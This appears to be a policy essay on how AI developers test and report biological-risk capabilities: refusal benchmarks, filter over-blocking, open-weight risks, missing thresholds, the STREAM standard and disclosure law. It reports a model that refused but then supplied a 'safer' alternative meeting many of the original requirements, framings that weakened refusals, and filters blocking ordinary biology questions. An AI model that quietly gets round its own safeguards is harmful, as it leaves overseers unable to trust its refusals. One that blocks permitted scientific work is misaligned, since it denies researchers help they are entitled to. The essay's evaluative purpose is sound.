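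Tests designed to measure refusals are more useful. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. GPT-5.5 answered the harmless prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 did, but was less likely to refuse the ones it should have refused. SecureBio drew no conclusion about the released product from this, because OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.5's content filter for the tests while GPT-5.4's was still on.

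Counting refusals isn't enough, because GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then helped anyway. On one task in ABLE, a SecureBio test of protein design, it refused in every run but still earned marks because it then offered a "safer" alternative that met many of the original requirements. On another, it declined to recommend a tool and then listed several correct ones. SecureBio could find this only by grading what came after the refusal.

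Grading all of the output would therefore be a good use for knowledge tests, if the questions covered material that a filter is supposed to block. Testers would need two scores. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions, reveals nothing about the answers when it refuses, and gets 45 of the other 65 right. The user has received 45 correct answers, and the model was right on 69% of the questions it attempted. The number of correct answers helps testers judge the safeguard, and the percentage is a rough guide to what an attacker might gain by getting past it.

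Neither figure shows how hard the safeguard is to get past. SecureBio found that harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals, but it didn't systematically try to break them. Measuring this requires people to actively attack the system, as in Anthropic's reward scheme.

### Filters that stop harmless questions

Treating a model as dangerous when it may not be puts few lives at risk, but it makes the model less useful to biologists. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put the robustness and coverage of its filters first so it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make them more precise later. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8.

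Filters will inevitably block some harmless questions when almost everyone who asks about biology is harmless. In an invented example, 100 of a million biology questions come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest would stop 99 dangerous questions and about 30,000 harmless ones. Cutting the 3% to 0.3% would still leave about 3,000 harmless questions blocked.

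In Anthropic's apps, users get an answer from Opus and a notice that the model has changed. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. The refusal may stop a long automated analysis halfway.

A wide filter most affects the people who would benefit most from the model. In the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, seven of the nine participants who answered rated the task impossible to complete without the model. Yet a wide filter is likely to catch advanced biology such as protecting plants from an engineered disease. Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted researchers access to Mythos, but that doesn't help someone who lacks the time or institutional backing to apply.

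Biology exams could measure over-blocking quite well. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's test of essential molecular biology methods. Such refusals make it harder to measure capability, but they give a developer important evidence of how its safeguards treat ordinary scientists. A developer could run the same questions after every change to its filters and publish the share they block.

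### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. When a developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people can run the model without the filters and train away the refusals. The developer can't ban these users or add safeguards to their copies later.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that it adds little to what people can already get. A low score is as useful for the first argument as it was in 2023, but it is now hard to obtain because a capable general model will probably beat the experts on VCT. The developer would need a harder test that the model fails, or good evidence about what novices can do with the model.

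The developer would also need to test modified versions of the model it releases. Someone with the weights can train the model on virology papers or connect it to a search engine, so a low score offers little reassurance if a few days of extra training would raise it. If the developer uses an unlearning method such as that of Li and colleagues, it would also have to show that the removed knowledge can't easily be restored.

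The preparedness report for Meta's Code World Model made the second argument by comparing WMDP-Bio scores. Such a comparison is fair only if people can also download the other models. A closed model may score higher, but if its filters work, an attacker gets less help from it than from a weaker model without filters.

Theft would put a closed model in the same position. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't believe that such states were making this a priority. Filters offer little protection against an attacker of that kind, so much still depends on the judgement that the model can't replace a world-class specialist.

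## Missing thresholds in published reports, and the replies

Outsiders can check a developer's judgement about risk only if the developer explains how it got from the test results to the conclusion. A typical system card gives a score, such as 59% on a virology test, and a conclusion, such as that the model is below the capability threshold. Critics complain that developers leave out the rule that connects the two, so readers can't tell which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion.

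*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* described what such a rule would involve for o1-preview. OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory test but released the model before the test was finished, and cited three multiple-choice tests instead. Those tests would have supported OpenAI's claim that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices in the laboratory if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model had clearly failed them. A developer could argue in a few sentences that both conditions hold.

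### Checking the charges against the system cards

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety, reviewed the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. He argued that the models' results often look strong and that the companies usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

He mainly criticized OpenAI for never explaining how it had decided that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, or what would have changed its mind. This is correct. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* includes human scores for three of the four biology tests, but no score at which OpenAI would have rated the models High.

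Stein-Perlman also wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on every test after the first. This overstates the result on the open-ended ProtocolQA, where only one version of o3 beat the median expert, and only slightly. That version had web access and no refusals, which makes it the best guide to what an attacker could get, so "matched" is defensible for it. Still, OpenAI could have told readers how much weight it gave this test, since the result was fairly reassuring.

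Stein-Perlman complained that Google had shared only six multiple-choice results, without human scores or an explanation of what would change its mind. Google had also summarised specialists' views of the model's open-ended answers, but it did not publish scores for those answers or its alert thresholds.

Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. Google said that the knowledge in these questions is necessary but not sufficient for severe harm, which suggests the second. If so, no multiple-choice score could have shown that the model was dangerous, and readers needed to know which answers to the open-ended questions would have shown it.

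The criticisms of Anthropic are harder to assess because it published more. Stein-Perlman wrote that the company didn't explain how it had determined that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. This is too harsh, at least for the planning trial. Anthropic gave a limit for acceptable risk, reported the results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and concluded that only Opus 4 was too close to the limit.

But he was right that Anthropic mostly left unclear what its thresholds meant and which tests the decision depended on. The company promised particular attention to the tests that most influenced its decisions, then presented all the tests in much the same way. Sonnet 4 reached the stated threshold on VCT, and Anthropic cleared the model anyway. Readers had to work out that reaching this threshold didn't count against a model. Anthropic also never explained how many thresholds a model would have to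 reach, or in what combination, before it needed stronger safeguards.

A company that publishes no results largely escapes this kind of scrutiny. Stein-Perlman dealt with Meta and Amazon in a footnote because neither had shared results he could criticise.

### Thresholds that were out of reach

Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. One was the upper threshold for the planning trial, a fivefold improvement, which would have meant significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. Ho and Berg noticed the same problem but said the threshold could make sense if scores could exceed 100%. They couldn't check because Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores.

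The alternative threshold is a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, it can't be reached either, but an average score of 80% can be.

A fivefold improvement is possible only when the control group scores 20% or less, and Anthropic's control groups all scored higher than that. Anthropic modelled the trial's thresholds on its real-world ones, and the figure makes more sense for real attacks, where the initial chance of success can be small. If an amateur had a 1% chance, a model could conceivably raise it to 5%. The same multiplier doesn't suit a marking scheme on which people without the model already score 25%.

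The mistake probably didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic compared both models with the lower limit of 2.8 times. But it misleads readers, because Opus 4's result of 2.53 looks about halfway to the dangerous level, even though the highest possible result was 4.

The other threshold required a model to match or beat expert performance on 27 of the 33 questions about biological weapons. If "expert performance" means the average expert's mark on each question, a model exactly as good as a typical expert would beat it on about half the questions, or 16 or 17 of them. With even odds on each question, and each result independent of the others, that model would reach 27 about once in 6,000 attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions. Anthropic described this result as well below the threshold of concern, but it is roughly what a specialist with a PhD might get.

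This calculation depends on a definition that Anthropic didn't publish. Ties counted towards the threshold, which would raise a typical expert's total by an unknown amount. If the company compared the model with the best expert on each question, 17 would be even more impressive. Either way, 27 is a strange threshold for ruling out danger, because a model could know as much as the specialists and stay below it. That threshold would have suited a test meant to prove that a model was dangerous.

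Stein-Perlman also complained that elicitation was often poor and mostly hidden from outsiders. In one of his clearest examples, which comes from AI research rather than biology, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of research engineering, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to give the model several attempts. Google acknowledged the recalculation in its updated card, which lists 0.73. A published threshold of 0.5 would have been useless to anyone who didn't know which method Google was using. A developer therefore has to publish the scoring method along with the threshold.

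### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, an independent researcher, and seven colleagues from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). They consulted 23 outside experts, some of them from AI companies. SecureBio makes several of the tests that developers report, so the group was not entirely disinterested, though the standard's requirements are the same for reports on SecureBio's tests as for reports on any others.

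The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risk and has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is about, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, and who or what marked the answers |
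| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human test-takers were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

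A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting it completely. Two of the criteria deal directly with missing thresholds.

The first is about individual tests. At a minimum, the developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and say so if the test isn't central to the decision. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. This would have cleared up most of the confusion about Sonnet 4 and VCT.

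The second requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer would raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. The conditions included beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

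Registering the conditions in advance stops a developer from changing them after it has seen an inconvenient score. Psychologists and other researchers adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could run weak tests, draw a reckless conclusion and still score well by describing everything honestly. That description is meant to let outsiders see that the conclusion was reckless.

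### Three reports compared

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the biology and chemistry benchmarks in the three reports that Stein-Perlman had criticised. They chose companies that were already among the most open. Two analysts first rated most of the tests independently, though only one rated those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. The companies could object before the ratings became final.

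All three authors had also helped write STREAM. The reports came out before the standard did, so low ratings show what information was missing, not that a company ignored the standard.

The researchers first took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports. On that generous measure, developers fully met 8 of 23 criteria and partly met another 8. Nobody met the remaining 7. (The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.)

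Individual tests scored much lower than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for LAB-Bench. Google's best was 5 of 19.

The companies often left out different information. Google published confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic published a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report just by copying what the others did. These counts give every criterion the same weight, even though a missing description of the graders matters much less than a missing threshold.

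None of the three reports contained an example question or full details of elicitation. Nor did any of them state concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how those thresholds together would lead to a different decision. OpenAI didn't publish its indicative thresholds.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that three reports from one spring can't represent the whole industry. Their general impression was that reporting had become more detailed.

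### What the replies answer

Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because publishing details can help attackers. A list of the steps at which a model helps most would show an attacker where to use it, and a detailed marking scheme for an attack plan would be a partial plan. This is a good reason not to publish the rubric for Anthropic's planning trial or its 33 questions about weapons.

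Secrecy doesn't explain why developers leave out thresholds for tests that are already public or deliberately harmless. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI would worry about a score of 60% on ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg likewise thought that secrecy couldn't be the only reason, because companies also omitted harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Even an example question needn't be dangerous if the developer blacks out the pathogen's name and other sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in its report on the 2024 human trial.

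A developer might also reply that it weighs many kinds of evidence and can't reduce its judgement to one cut-off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's decision as "holistic" and led by experts. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, since nobody is sure how much weight each test deserves. It is a fair reply to a demand for a single binding threshold, but Stein-Perlman asked what would change the companies' minds, and a person who relies on judgement can usually answer that. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, which they could revise if they learned something new.

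Fixed thresholds may also invite gaming. If a score of 60% triggers expensive safeguards, a team under pressure might stop improving its prompts when the model reaches 58%. Keeping the threshold secret from the public doesn't prevent this, because the people with an incentive to game it already know it. Publishing it would let outsiders notice a run of scores just below the threshold. The risk of gaming is a better reason to have someone else run the test than to keep the threshold secret.

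Developers can also reply that outside partners see more than the public does. Anthropic, for example, shares its complete assessment with the organisations that test its models before release. This partly answers the criticism that the company evaluates its own models, but the public benefits only if those organisations can report what they found.

In 2026, SecureBio published its own results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 alongside expert scores. Its report covers what the model could do, but doesn't check whether OpenAI's conclusion followed from OpenAI's evidence. Google DeepMind doesn't name the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro for chemical and biological risks. It summarises their findings and says they were consistent with its own, but readers have only the company's statement as evidence.

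### Having a third party vouch for secret details

McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to keep dangerous details secret without asking the public to trust the developer. The developer removes the sensitive material from its report, gives that material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no credit for the omission.

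If a threshold is secret, a useful statement would confirm that the independent body received it before testing began, that the result fell on the side the developer claimed, and that the withheld details were sensitive. The public would then know that a threshold existed and that the developer hadn't changed it, without knowing the threshold itself.

Anthropic already has a stricter arrangement for nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, but the arrangement shows that a government body can assess a model without revealing its methods, even to the developer.

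An independent body would need skilled staff, access to models before release and the freedom to publish an unfavourable statement. That freedom may be the hardest to secure if the body depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, which would go well beyond vouching for a few thresholds.

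### Whether later reports improved

Developers did start to publish more about their methods. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* credited a later OpenAI card with describing the elicitation set-up, human and expert baselines, and quantitative measures. For Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, Google DeepMind described red-teaming that compared the model's help at each stage with what people could find on the web. The company also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

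The Gemini 3 Pro report also shows why unpublished thresholds are still a problem. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for CBRN weapons in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November, although it scored better on LAB-Bench and showed no significant change on VCT.

Google had revised its framework in the meantime. The critical level used to depend on whether a model could significantly assist someone with few resources. Now it depends on whether the help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Google considers the new alert threshold better calibrated to real-world harm. It may well be. But Google published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two models comes from the models themselves. (Google kept its safeguards on as a precaution, and further analysis had convinced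 it that Deep Think was below the critical level after all.)

In 2026, Anthropic kept publishing thresholds for individual tests, though crossing one no longer triggered any particular action. It came closest to what STREAM asks for when it stated how many top ratings from experts would have worried it about Claude Mythos Preview. xAI placed two of its models below a threshold that it never revealed. Google updated its framework again in April, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

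So readers can now learn more about how developers test their models, but they often can't learn what result would have changed the decision. Official guidance could leave the same gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which involved safety institutes from several countries, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, document the method, specify which model they tested and report uncertainty, all of which a developer could do without mentioning a threshold.

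In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues proposed a method for judging whether a model's uplift exceeds a threshold, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Developers that adopt such a method will have to choose a threshold, though they could still keep it secret.

### What the law requires

Until 2025, developers decided for themselves what to disclose. The European Union and California have since set disclosure requirements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

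The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is the nearest legal equivalent to STREAM's criterion on falsification.

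The Code entitles the public to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The Code therefore does more to address the criticism that nobody can check a developer's reasoning than the criticism that the public can't.

METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer, to show what compliance might look like. The framework has sections on rigorous evaluation, independent external assessors, and what model reports should contain and when to update them.

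California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

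A developer under this law can't leave a sensitive part out of a required document without comment. It could probably still comply by publishing a threshold described only in words and a summary that doesn't connect that threshold to any score. The law requires a threshold and results, but largely leaves the rule connecting them up to the developer.

### A sample paragraph

Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation would take more work. A developer could give most of this explanation in one paragraph per test. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary model called Larch. The threshold applies to the whole confidence interval, so that the developer can't clear the model because its score was slightly low by chance.

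> The company gave Larch 300 multiple-select questions about problems in ordinary laboratory work. Each question has five statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing scores about 3%. Testers used a version of Larch that does not refuse questions, gave it web search, and ran the test five times. Larch averaged 31% (95% confidence interval 26% to 36%). Forty biologists with PhDs averaged 38% (34% to 42%) on the same questions with the same marking. They also had web access, and could spend up to 30 minutes on each question. A week before testing, the company filed a rule with a government safety institute. If the whole interval for Larch was below 25%, the average score of biology undergraduates, the company would treat the result as strong evidence that Larch lacks expert-level troubleshooting knowledge. Otherwise, it would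 assume that Larch may have this knowledge and turn on its biology filters before release. The interval was not below 25%, so the filters are on for all users. The company will reconsider them if a human trial in June shows that Larch improves novices' success rate by less than five percentage points, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The institute has seen the full results and confirms in the attached statement that the company followed its rule.
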